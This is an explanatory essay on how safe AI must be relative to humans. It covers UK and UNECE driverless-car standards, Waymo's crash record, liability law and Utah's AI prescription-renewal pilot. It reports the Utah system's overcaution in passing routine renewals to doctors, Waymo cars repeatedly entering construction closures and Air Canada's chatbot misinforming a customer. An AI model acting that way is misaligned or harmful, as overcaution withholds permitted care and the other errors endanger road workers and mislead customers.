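The hospital might still have a good reason to wait. If the ten missed patients were mostly young women whose symptoms the nurse would have recognised, switching to the AI would shift care from them to other patients. The hospital can find out by running the AI alongside the nurse for a few months and comparing the cases each misses. If it finds no such pattern, the argument for an extra margin is much weaker. It could then start using the AI at 90% and require the physicians' 95% in the contract for the next version.

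## How often a driverless car may fail

A hospital can set its own terms when it buys an AI system. A driverless car also endangers people who had no say in the purchase, such as pedestrians and other drivers, so governments have had to decide how safe it must be. British law already used the careful and competent driver as the benchmark for judging whether a person is driving safely, as the UK government's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) explains. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies the same benchmark to cars that drive themselves.

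### Three benchmarks

Before the Act, the Law Commission of England and Wales and its Scottish counterpart reviewed the law on driverless cars for four years. According to the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper, they considered three benchmarks. A driverless car could have to be

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver,
- as safe as a human driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, or
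- safer overall than the average human driver.

Everyone who responded to the Commissions wanted driverless cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about the benchmark. The Commissions recommended that the law require ministers to set one.

The choice matters because one car can pass one benchmark and fail another. Here are some invented figures for injury crashes over 100 million miles:

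| | Crashes it causes | Crashes others cause | Total | Benchmarks it meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 200 | 200 | 400 | |
| Careful and competent driver | 60 | 120 | 180 | |
| Car A | 100 | 150 | 250 | Average driver |
| Car B | 0 | 450 | 450 | Driver who is never at fault |
| Car C | 20 | 100 | 120 | Average driver; careful and competent driver |

Car B never causes a crash, but it brakes so abruptly that other drivers keep running into it. A strict rule about fault would allow Car B and ban Car C, although Car C is in about a quarter as many crashes. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) describe a similar imaginary fleet, which other cars hit from behind twice as often as they hit human-driven cars. They would require a driverless car to do better than human drivers both on the crashes it causes and on all the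 crashes it is in.

Car A shows why being safer than the average driver may not be enough. The average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a careful and competent driver is safer than average. The UK government (2022) made this point when it first proposed careful and competent driving as the benchmark.

### Why Britain expects some crashes

From 17 June to 9 September 2026, the British government consulted the public on a draft statement of safety principles. Ministers will use the final version to decide whether a car may drive itself on public roads.

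The government expects driverless cars to prevent many crashes. Human error contributed to 88% of the collisions recorded in Great Britain in 2020, and driverless cars avoid errors caused by alcohol or fatigue. Collisions would not fall by the full 88%, because driverless cars make errors of their own and other people will still drive into them. The government also notes that driverless cars may behave differently from human drivers, which could create new risks while both share the road. It therefore says that expecting no collisions is "unrealistic".

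The Act allows a standard "equivalent to or higher than" that of careful and competent drivers. The government proposes "equivalent to", as a minimum, for three reasons:

1. Nobody has defined the higher standard. When the government asked in 2025 what driving above the careful and competent level would look like, many of the behaviours people named were ones that careful and competent drivers already show.
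2. New United Nations rules use the careful and competent driver too, so a higher British standard could force developers to meet extra requirements.
3. Extra requirements would probably slow down approval and delay the safety benefits. RAND's model of the cost of waiting rests on the same reasoning.

The first reason is weaker than it looks, because the UK government admits that its 2025 exercise didn't produce a clear definition of careful and competent driving either. Courts have long applied the phrase to people, but they have much less experience applying it to a machine that can look in every direction at once and react faster than any person. Such a machine might crash as rarely as a careful driver while taking risks that a careful driver wouldn't.

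### Behaviours instead of a number

Some people suggested a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or a record as good as the safest drivers', but the government decided against this. Britain has no large driverless fleets, and small trials won't produce enough data for a statistically sound comparison for some time. Crash rates differ between types of road, and problems with some police forces' records make local comparisons unreliable. Crash statistics also arrive too late, since ministers have to decide before a car has driven many miles.

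The draft instead lists ten principles about how a car should behave. It should control its movements smoothly, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather and stay within the conditions it was designed for. It should obey traffic laws, including temporary restrictions at roadworks, and respond safely to the emergency services. It should also avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users. Two British agencies have already adapted the framework driving examiners use to assess driverless cars. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more demanding comparison, with a driver good enough to start training as an examiner.

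The government reasons that if each driverless car behaves like a careful and competent driver, the cars together will be as safe as such drivers. A driving test supports this kind of inference fairly well for people, because someone who handles twenty junctions safely will probably handle the next one. The inference is riskier for a learned system, which may fail in a situation that people find easy. Ministers will have to publish a yearly assessment of how safely driverless cars are performing. This should reveal such failures, but only once the cars are on the road.

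### What the public thought

When the previous government proposed the careful and competent standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some objectors wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that the cars could meet this one. In 2025, some respondents again thought the standard was too low for machines with such capabilities. Others thought a higher standard would delay the cars, and one feared that very cautious cars would provoke people into driving more aggressively. A survey by the consultancy DG Cities found that requiring more than careful and competent driving could significantly increase public support.

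The government also commissioned six workshops in three places, where members of the public had time to discuss the standard. Participants gave it moderate support, and were more willing to accept it once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's. They found its wording somewhat ambiguous, and explained it by describing how someone who met it would drive rather than by using crash statistics. One participant suggested the advanced driving test as a benchmark, and others liked the idea.

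These participants seem less demanding than the Swedish respondents who wanted AI to do better than nurses, but they judged driverless cars against a driver who is always careful, not against people's actual driving record.

ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) supports the draft on behalf of the transport technology industry. BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' association, reports that the final statement is expected to go to Parliament in 2027. The government had not announced a decision by early December 2026.

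### A human benchmark and a safety case

On 24 June, a week after the British consultation opened, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully driverless cars. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the car must be at least as safe as a competent human driver, and its manufacturer must make a safety case.

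A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car poses no unreasonable risk. The part about roadworks might go like this:

1. The claim is that the car does not drive into closed lanes.
2. Track tests show that it recognises cones and barriers by day, at night and in rain, early enough to stop.
3. Simulations cover thousands of other layouts, and comparisons with real roads show that the simulator is realistic.
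4. If the car can't tell whether a lane is closed, it slows down and moves away from the doubtful area, and further tests show that it does this safely.

The human benchmark sets the required level of safety. Until there are enough crash statistics to check whether a car meets it, the safety case gives regulators grounds for believing that it does. Manufacturers must then monitor their cars in use and report on them, which can expose a mistake in the safety case. Like the rules for flight software, this approach relies partly on how carefully people developed the system, but it also requires evidence of how the finished car drives. Its weakness is that a safety case can only address dangers that somebody thought of.

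Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's analysis of the draft from January, notes that the draft set no numerical limits on crashes. The draft did require that the car's driving "shall not cause a collision", and that the car should try to reduce the severity of any collision it can't avoid. It therefore combined the careful driver with something close to the Law Commissions' driver who is never at fault. Taken literally, the ban on causing a collision would rule out Car C, and no large fleet could be sure of always meeting it. Regulators may have to treat it as an aim for designers instead.

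Countries still have to put the rules into their own law, and the American government's support doesn't make them binding in the United States. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave the rules' expected start date as within about a month, while the British consultation paper had given it as early 2027.

### Waymo's record

The best evidence on how often driverless cars actually fail comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities. Up to the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

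| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone was injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Someone was seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Over the whole distance, Waymo's cars were in about 180 injury crashes, while average drivers would have been in about 1,020. For serious crashes, the figures are about 3 and 58. Waymo's count would include a crash involving a car like Car B even if another driver was at fault, because it includes crashes regardless of fault.

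The Waymo figures come from crash reports that American regulators require. The human figures come from police records, which Waymo adjusts in two ways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and it adds injury crashes not reported to the police, which it estimates are 32% of the total. Without the second adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about three quarters instead of 82%. The reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%, and that comparison doesn't use the second adjustment.

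Waymo is analysing its own product, but it has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals and lets anyone download the data. The cars' newer safety equipment probably doesn't explain much of the difference. In a separate study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models.

The size of the advantage depends on where the cars drive. Waymo had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and 65% fewer in Los Angeles, mainly because the human rate is much higher in San Francisco. The advantage also depends on the type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer crashes with other vehicles at junctions than human drivers, but only 48% fewer rear-end crashes, which now make up almost half of its injury crashes.

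The data also don't cover some driving conditions. None of the five areas gets much snow, and the comparison leaves out freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars only use urban roads mapped in advance.

Strictly, these results show only that Waymo beats the average driver. To calculate a crash rate for attentive, sober drivers, Waymo would need to know how many miles they drive, and it says those data aren't available. But careful and competent drivers would do better than Waymo only if they had less than a fifth of the average driver's injury crashes, including those that other people cause. That seems unlikely, so Waymo's cars probably meet the British benchmark for injury crashes on city streets.

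### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

Waymo does not yet compare deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough. Koopman and Widen put the American average at one death per 74 million miles, so average drivers covering Waymo's distance would have about 3.7 deaths on average. By chance, they would have one or none about 12% of the time. A single death over that distance would therefore be very weak evidence that a fleet was safer than average drivers.

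A fleet would have to drive about 222 million miles without a death to show, by the rule of three, that it was safer than the American average. In Britain, where there is one death per 192 million miles, it would need about 576 million. A large fleet will probably have some deaths even if it is much safer than people, and then it needs more miles. The table gives the approximate distance a fleet must drive to have an 80% chance of showing, at the 5% significance level, that it is safer than the average American driver. The last column uses Waymo's figure of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers.

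| How much safer the car really is | Miles needed to compare deaths | Miles needed to compare injury crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 billion | 160 million |
| 50% | 1.4 billion | 5 million |
| 80% | 470 million | 1.7 million |

Waymo has driven far enough to detect even a 10% reduction in injury crashes, because injuries are much more common than deaths. To detect a reduction in deaths, it would need to have driven nearly twice as far, even if its cars were 80% safer. Researchers can use the number of serious injuries to predict the number of deaths, but the prediction could be wrong if driverless cars have an unusual mix of crashes.

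The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same and that crashes are independent. Developers update the software regularly, and Koopman and Widen warn that one faulty update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before anyone could withdraw it. A power cut that turned off a city's traffic lights could affect hundreds of cars at once. A good record over the past billion miles would be poor evidence of how likely either event is.

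### Three cars in a closed lane

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes how another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic the next day, and an officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it down. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

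Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. It stopped freeway rides in May after similar incidents and recalled 3,871 cars in June, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. It updated the software and resumed freeway rides in late July. After the November ban, it also stopped freeway rides in other states. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that Waymo must show that its cars can safely recognise and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they can return to California's freeways.

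Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. Because they injured no one, they couldn't have affected the company's injury rate, even if that rate had included freeways. The rate doesn't distinguish between a car that drives through a work site without hitting anyone and one that never enters the site.

An average per mile can also make a common failure look rare. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles on freeways, comes across 1,000 closures and enters ten of them. That is only one error per million miles, but one for every hundred closures. If people get one closure in 10,000 wrong, the fleet is 100 times as likely as a human driver to enter a closure where road crews may be working, even if it has far fewer crashes overall. To judge Waymo fairly, the department would need to know how many closures Waymo's cars handled correctly.

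Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, calls such patterns risk hot spots and gives closed construction areas as an example. In an extreme case, Koopman imagines that driverless cars reduce American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. Few people would consider those cars safe enough.

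Waymo's results show no sign that risk has shifted towards the groups it measures. Injury crashes fell by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. But Waymo publishes no separate figure for road workers, so a shift in risk towards them could easily go unnoticed.

The ban also made journeys longer and may have led some passengers to switch to human drivers, who crash more often. But the department limited these harms by barring the cars only from the kind of road where the problem had occurred. Waymo continued to give more than half a million rides a week on other streets. Since an earlier repair had failed, it was reasonable for the department to ask for proof that the next one worked, even from a company with such a good record.

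### A good record and a negligent act

Koopman and Widen also object to using a good average as an excuse for a particular crash. Someone who has driven perfectly for 40 years and then causes a crash by running a red light while drunk is still guilty, though a court may consider the record when it sets the penalty. In their words, a person who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They want to apply the same rule to computer drivers, so even one that halved road deaths would have no excuse for running a red light and killing someone.

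A red light is a simple case because the rule is clear, but a collision in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 was harder to judge. During school drop-off, a child ran out from behind a parked car and a Waymo hit her. She had minor injuries and walked away. Waymo argued that its car had braked faster than a person could have, so a human driver would have hit her harder. *Better Than Whom?* (2026), an essay in the transport newsletter Changing Lanes, accepts that this is almost certainly true, but asks whether a careful driver would already have slowed down on seeing the children, the crossing guard and the double-parked cars.

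A short calculation shows how both points can be right. If a child appears at a distance *d*, a driver travelling at speed *v* who reacts after a time *t* and then brakes at a rate *a* reaches the child at a speed of

√(*v*² − 2*a*(*d* − *vt*)),

or stops in time if the expression under the root is negative. The table uses a distance of 10 metres and firm braking of 7 metres per second squared. The speeds and reaction times are invented, not taken from the Santa Monica crash.

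| | Speed before | Reaction time | Speed on reaching the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | 25 mph | 0.3 seconds | 13 mph |
| Ordinary driver | 25 mph | 1 second | 25 mph |
| Careful driver | 15 mph | 1 second | Stops just in time |

A driverless car can be much safer overall than an ordinary driver and still hit a child whom a careful driver would have avoided. Koopman would judge the car by what the careful driver would have done.

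Critics reply that after any crash, people can say the car should have gone more slowly, so a standard applied only in hindsight might never clear it. They add that developers need to know in advance what counts as careful. Changing Lanes also warns that regulators' demands for explanations could become rules, and that companies would then avoid busy streets, where their cars may do the most good. Marchant (2020) similarly wrote in a law article that because driverless cars can avoid more crashes than people can, an injured person could argue after almost any crash that the car should have avoided it. Manufacturers might then pay more in damages even as total crashes fell.

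Changing Lanes concedes that the argument about hindsight is weak in the Santa Monica case, because any experienced driver would have recognised the danger before the child appeared. The essay therefore recommends firm rules, set in advance, for places where the danger is obvious, such as school zones, construction sites and the streets around a stadium after a match. Elsewhere, companies would have to disclose what the car perceived and how it responded, and regulators would promise not to treat every bad outcome as proof of fault. The proposal gives developers something definite to build and would cover both the school and the freeway closures.

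Koopman treats being no worse than human drivers as one of several conditions that a driverless car must meet, and sees no reason to delay the cars for further improvement once they meet all of them. Koopman and Widen ask for "vanishingly small amounts" of negligent driving from a computer driver, rather than none. A fleet that gave half a million rides a week and ran a red light once in ten million rides would do so two or three times a year. A regulator could reasonably license that fleet and still require the company to answer for each of those red lights.

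## Who answers for the error

A company held responsible for a car that ran a red light pays a fine or compensates someone. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 21 May show other ways a person can answer for a mistake. The board interviewed clinicians on probation, approved supervisors for two of them and moved both to quarterly check-ins. It supported suspending the licence of a doctor who had missed reports and failed an audit of continuing education. The board also discussed an AI system that renews prescriptions, but had no comparable measures for it.

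Patients tolerate a doctor's occasional mistakes partly because they can ask the doctor what happened, a hospital can retrain the doctor, a court can award damages, and a board can end the doctor's career. AI has rough equivalents for most of these. Investigators can read the records of what a system received and produced, though the reasons the system gives may not be the real ones. Its developer can correct every copy, and a government can withdraw it. But an AI owns nothing that a court could take, so somebody else has to pay. Participants in Lima and colleagues' experiments mostly blamed designers and users. Courts have two main ways of deciding between designers and users.

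### Carelessness and defects

A person is negligent if they take less care than a reasonable person would have taken in the same position. They have to pay damages if this harms someone they owed that care. Courts compare a doctor with a reasonable doctor, much as British law compares a driver with a careful and competent one.

Under product liability, the maker or seller pays for harm caused by a defect in the thing sold. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, describes three kinds of defect in American law:

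- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the blueprint, as in a soda bottle that explodes. The maker has to pay however careful it was, which lawyers call strict liability.
- A design defect is a fault in the blueprint itself. Some courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have made the product safer at an acceptable cost. Others ask whether it is as safe as consumers expect.
- A failure to warn is a defect in what the maker told users about the risks.

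Suppose a doctor uses an AI tool that reads patients' records and recommends whether to renew their prescriptions. One patient takes a blood thinner and has recently started a second drug that makes bleeding more likely. The record lists the second drug under a foreign brand name. The tool doesn't recognise it and recommends renewal, the doctor agrees, and the patient has a bleed that costs $200,000.

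If the patient sues the doctor for negligence, the result depends on what reasonable doctors do. The patient wins if those doctors read the list of drugs themselves. But if they rely on the tool because it has been right thousands of times, the patient loses, provided nothing warned this doctor of the error.

If the patient sues the maker over a defective product, the doctor's conduct matters much less. There is no manufacturing defect, because this copy of the tool is the same as all the others. But suppose that, for $1 per renewal, the maker could have added a program that looks up foreign brand names and would prevent one such bleed in every 50,000 renewals. At $200,000 per bleed, the program would save $4 per renewal. A court could therefore call the design defective, and the patient would win. If the program cost $6 per renewal, the patient would lose under this test but might still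 win under the test based on consumers' expectations.

If the tool had flagged the unknown name and the doctor had ignored the flag, the patient would instead have a strong case against the doctor and a weak one against the maker.

An employer normally has to pay for an employee's carelessness at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The law is less clear when an AI does the employee's job. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. When he took the case to a Canadian tribunal, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this, found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about 800 Canadian dollars.

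### Errors that users can't foresee

Selbst thinks the choice between negligence and product liability reflects what we take AI to be. If it is a robot that makes decisions by itself, only product liability matters. If it is more like a "fancy calculator", the person using it should take reasonable care. Selbst prefers the second view for tools that advise people, because otherwise professionals could escape their duties "by buying a fancier computer". But negligence law may then leave victims with nothing:

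1. Nobody is negligent unless they could have avoided the harm by taking more care.
2. People use many AI tools because the tools find patterns that people can't see.
3. When such a tool gives a surprising answer, its user often can't tell whether it has found something or gone wrong.
4. A user who accepts a wrong answer is therefore often not negligent, and the victim can't recover anything from them.

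Suppose 100 patients a year are injured at a hospital and 60 of them can show that a doctor was careless, which leaves 40 without compensation. An AI tool then halves the injuries to 50, but only 5 of those patients can show carelessness, so 45 go without compensation even though the hospital is much safer.

Courts usually solve such problems as people become familiar with a technology and learn what careful use looks like. Selbst doubts that this will happen quickly enough with AI, because companies keep their systems secret, the systems change fast, and what works in one setting may not work in another. Selbst would at least require developers to make AI interpretable and transparent.

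The argument is strongest for tools that detect what people can't. It is weaker for the missed blood-thinner interaction, which the doctor could have found by reading the record. A hospital that can't foresee a particular error may still know roughly how often the tool errs. A court could decide that a reasonable hospital wouldn't have used the tool without a second check, even if the doctor did nothing wrong.

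### Judging computers like people, and people like computers

The law professor Ryan Abbott worries about the opposite problem, that makers of safe machines will pay too much. In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), Abbott argues roughly as follows:

1. A person who injures someone pays only if they were careless, but a manufacturer may have to pay for a defect however careful it was.
2. A business that replaces people with a machine can therefore face higher damages, even if the machine injures fewer people.
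3. If the supplier can show that a computer is safer than a reasonable person, courts should judge its accidents by negligence. They would look at what the computer did, as they would with a person, and the supplier would pay if it did worse than a reasonable person would have done.
4. Once such computers are widely available, they should set the standard for people too.

Suppose human drivers injure four people per million miles, two of them through carelessness, and each injury costs $100,000. The drivers or their insurers pay $200,000. A machine injures three people over the same distance, but if all three injuries are attributed to defects, its maker pays $300,000. Under Abbott's rule, the maker would pay only for injuries that a reasonable driver would have avoided. If that applies to one of the three, the maker would pay $100,000, so the safer option would also be cheaper.

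The other two victims would then get nothing, and the maker would have less reason to prevent injuries like theirs. The problem may also be smaller than the example suggests. As Selbst describes American law, only manufacturing defects lead automatically to strict liability. Courts that judge a design by weighing costs against benefits already ask something close to whether the designer was careless.

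Abbott's fourth step would hold people to the standard of a computer. A driver who needs a second to react to a child in the road might have to pay damages because a computer would have reacted in 0.3 seconds. Abbott accepts that people could eventually be liable even if they had done their best. They could still drive, but their insurance would probably cost more.

### A bar that moves

Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, also wants to judge AI by negligence, but thinks that reasonable people set too low a bar because AI can and should do better than they do at many tasks. Comparing AI only with other AI is often impossible, since there may be too few systems. Diamantis would therefore compare each system with people and machines together. An AI would be negligent if it caused injuries more often than the combined rate for everyone doing the same activity:

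combined rate = people's share × people's rate + machines' share × machines' rate.

Suppose people always have 4 injury crashes per million miles, and a particular model of driverless car has 2.5.

| | Machines' share of miles | Machines' average rate | Combined rate | Is the car negligent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1% | 3 | 3.99 | No |
| Later | 50% | 2 | 3.00 | No |
| Much later | 90% | 1 | 1.30 | Yes |

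The car hasn't changed, but its competitors have improved and taken over most of the driving. Its maker would have to improve it, withdraw it or pay for the injuries it causes.

Diamantis says the rule would encourage companies to release all the systems that make us safer overall, and no others. That is roughly right if a system replaces typical drivers. But a car with a rate of 4.5 would count as negligent at every stage in the table, even though it would make the roads safer if it replaced only drunk drivers with a rate of 10. If machines did all the driving, any model worse than average would be negligent, however safe they all were.

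Small companies would also depend on luck. A fleet with a true rate of 3 crashes per million miles should have about six crashes in 2 million miles, but it has roughly a 15% chance of having nine or more and exceeding a bar of 4 per million.

Under a rule based on rates, a victim's case also depends on other people's accidents. Someone hit by a car that ran a red light would lose if the rest of the fleet had a good enough record, which is the kind of excuse Koopman and Widen reject. Diamantis's rule seems more useful for deciding whether a system should be on the road than for deciding who pays after a particular crash.

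### What Europeans are entitled to expect

The European Union has chosen to strengthen product liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. A victim doesn't have to show that anybody was careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

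Courts will consider, among other things, how the maker presented the product, how people could be expected to use it, and whether it can keep learning after it is sold. They must ask what the public is entitled to expect, which may differ from what the victim expected. The Swedes who wanted an AI to catch every emergency wouldn't necessarily be entitled to that.

The directive doesn't settle whether people may expect an AI to be as reliable as a doctor or as a calculator. Advertising could make a difference, because a company that sells an "AI doctor" will find it hard to argue that patients should have expected less from it than from a doctor.

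The European standard, unlike Diamantis's, doesn't make a product defective merely because a better one comes out later. But makers are still responsible for defects their own updates introduce and for failing to supply updates needed for safety.

The directive also addresses part of Selbst's worry by reducing what victims will have to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the victim may only have to show that a defect is likely. The patient with the bleed could argue that people are entitled to expect a renewal tool to recognise the drugs in their records, and would not have to work out what a better design would have cost.

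Makers can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence in some cases. The defence probably won't protect a developer who knew that its system missed some drug interactions but couldn't predict which ones. The directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a customer whose bank's AI agent sent money to the wrong account would have to rely on other laws.

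### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah has been testing how an AI might be held responsible for a doctor's work. In January 2026, the company Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions there. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal law don't technically allow this, but Utah waived the requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

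The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs an old prescription label or pill bottle.
2. The system checks a national prescription database for anything more recent.
3. It asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent tests.
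4. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor.

The system may renew only 192 listed drugs. It can't start new treatments, change doses or handle controlled substances, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any time.

Doctors review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal after it is sent, and from then on they check 5–10% of renewals each month. If they found no serious errors in the first 250 patients, the rule of three would tell them only that the error rate is probably below 1.2%. If they found none in all 1,250, the rate would probably be below 0.24%. If the system later handled 10,000 renewals a month and made ten serious errors, the monthly check would catch, on average, at most one of them.

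Under the agreement, harmed patients can still use any legal remedy against Doctronic. But the state's licensing division will not pursue a clinician for unprofessional conduct who is only the named prescriber and doesn't deal directly with the patient. Once doctors check only a sample of renewals, a doctor could be named on a renewal they never looked at, and the division wouldn't discipline them for it.

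Doctronic says it has the first malpractice insurance policy of its kind for an AI. But an insurer pays only when its customer is liable. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that the courts haven't worked out liability in such cases because nobody has asked them to.

Mello also pointed out in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) that Doctronic's own terms of service disclaimed liability. The terms said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. If a court had upheld them, the insurer might have owed almost nothing. In its *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026, the state's AI office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals. The State of Utah's *Healthcare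 AI*, slides for the medical board, lists changes to the terms to clarify liability.

### The first five months

The state published the first five months' results in May. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives them as percentages, which work out as follows for every 1,000 requests:

| The AI's decision | Requests | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
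|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | 655 | 65 (wanted more information) |
| Pass to a doctor | 280 | 193 | 87 (thought it overcautious) |

The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second doctor reviewed the disputed renewals and usually agreed with the AI. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals, so the table includes about 22 that neither approved.

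The 97% figure is biased in the system's favor, because second doctors reviewed only the objections. They might also have objected to some of the 655 renewals that the first doctor approved. If they had objected to 9% of those, both doctors would have approved only 83% of the AI's recommendations. Still, the state says that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and it rated the risk in the disputed cases as generally mild.

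Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the renewals, and the sample was small. They judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem it hadn't asked about. The board's chair made a similar point in May about patients who leave out part of their medical history.

After about three months, the AI office reported on its page about the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it had received no reports of a serious safety incident and did not yet have solid evidence of benefits. Outside testers had found that the system might be vulnerable to deliberate misuse.

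TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the office as calling overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that it could adjust the system to approve more requests. This change would let through more renewals that a doctor should have seen, unless the system gets better at recognising difficult cases.

### Which human standard?

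The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and adjust the dose if necessary. Without this review, patients might stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

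The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. They invited the board, which has only an advisory role, to review the results and future proposals. They also objected that the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting. The board did so unanimously in May.

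One of the critics' main complaints was that the AI didn't have access to patients' full medical records. A prescription database shows which drugs a patient collected, but not that their kidneys have got worse or that a hospital told them to stop taking one of the drugs. The AI office replied in its memorandum that requiring full records would hold the AI to a "standard not currently met by several conventional channels". Online doctors often renew prescriptions for patients whose records they can't see. Doctors covering for colleagues work through queues of refill requests with little individual review. Pharmacists in most states, including Utah, can give an emergency refill based on past prescriptions alone.

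This is the human standard, and much depends on which human the office chooses for comparison. The office concedes that the comparison isn't "a complete defense". An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember them. The AI also renews drugs for long-term illnesses, where old test results matter most. A pharmacist's emergency refill is meant to last until the patient can reach a doctor, so it is a poor benchmark for a system that may renew the same drug repeatedly.

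But about 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, and a strict rule could exclude many of the people the pilot is supposed to help. As a compromise, the office recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or accept a free online appointment, and record why any patient declined both.

For some drugs, the office proposed much stricter rules. It wanted to remove flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list. Patients on certain blood thinners would have to answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a doctor after about 90 days. The office based these requirements on what could go wrong with each drug and didn't limit them to what pharmacists or online doctors already do.

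### A licence for software

After seven months the pilot was still in its first phase, with doctors approving every renewal. The five-month figures appear to be the latest detailed results, but the state has since started an independent evaluation and set up a working group with the board. It has also gone ahead with other pilots, including acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, as Stevens (2026) reported on 5 October in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, names Legion, Nolla and August AI as the other companies involved and reports that two large health systems have signed on. For Legion, which renews some psychiatric drugs, the Utah Department of Commerce again waived some professional discipline but none of the patients' legal remedies.

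Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group that supported the board's call for suspension, objects that no software holds a medical licence. It argues that clinicians remain liable while AI companies try to avoid equivalent accountability. It wants a licensed clinician to review each patient's circumstances and take responsibility for the decision. It also wants companies to record what the AI relied on, what it recommended and how the clinician responded, so that a board could investigate an error much as it would a doctor's.

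Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, would instead give AI something like its own licence. Regulators approve medical devices for narrow tasks, but a general-purpose model can interpret test results, choose doses and advise patients, which is closer to what a clinician does. Bressman would have a national body define the skills an AI must show before it practises, require tests for invented facts and unpredictable variation, and monitor the AI afterwards. Passing a medical exam wouldn't be enough. Utah's slides include a similar idea among several long-term options, with a "digital residency" that the state would monitor.

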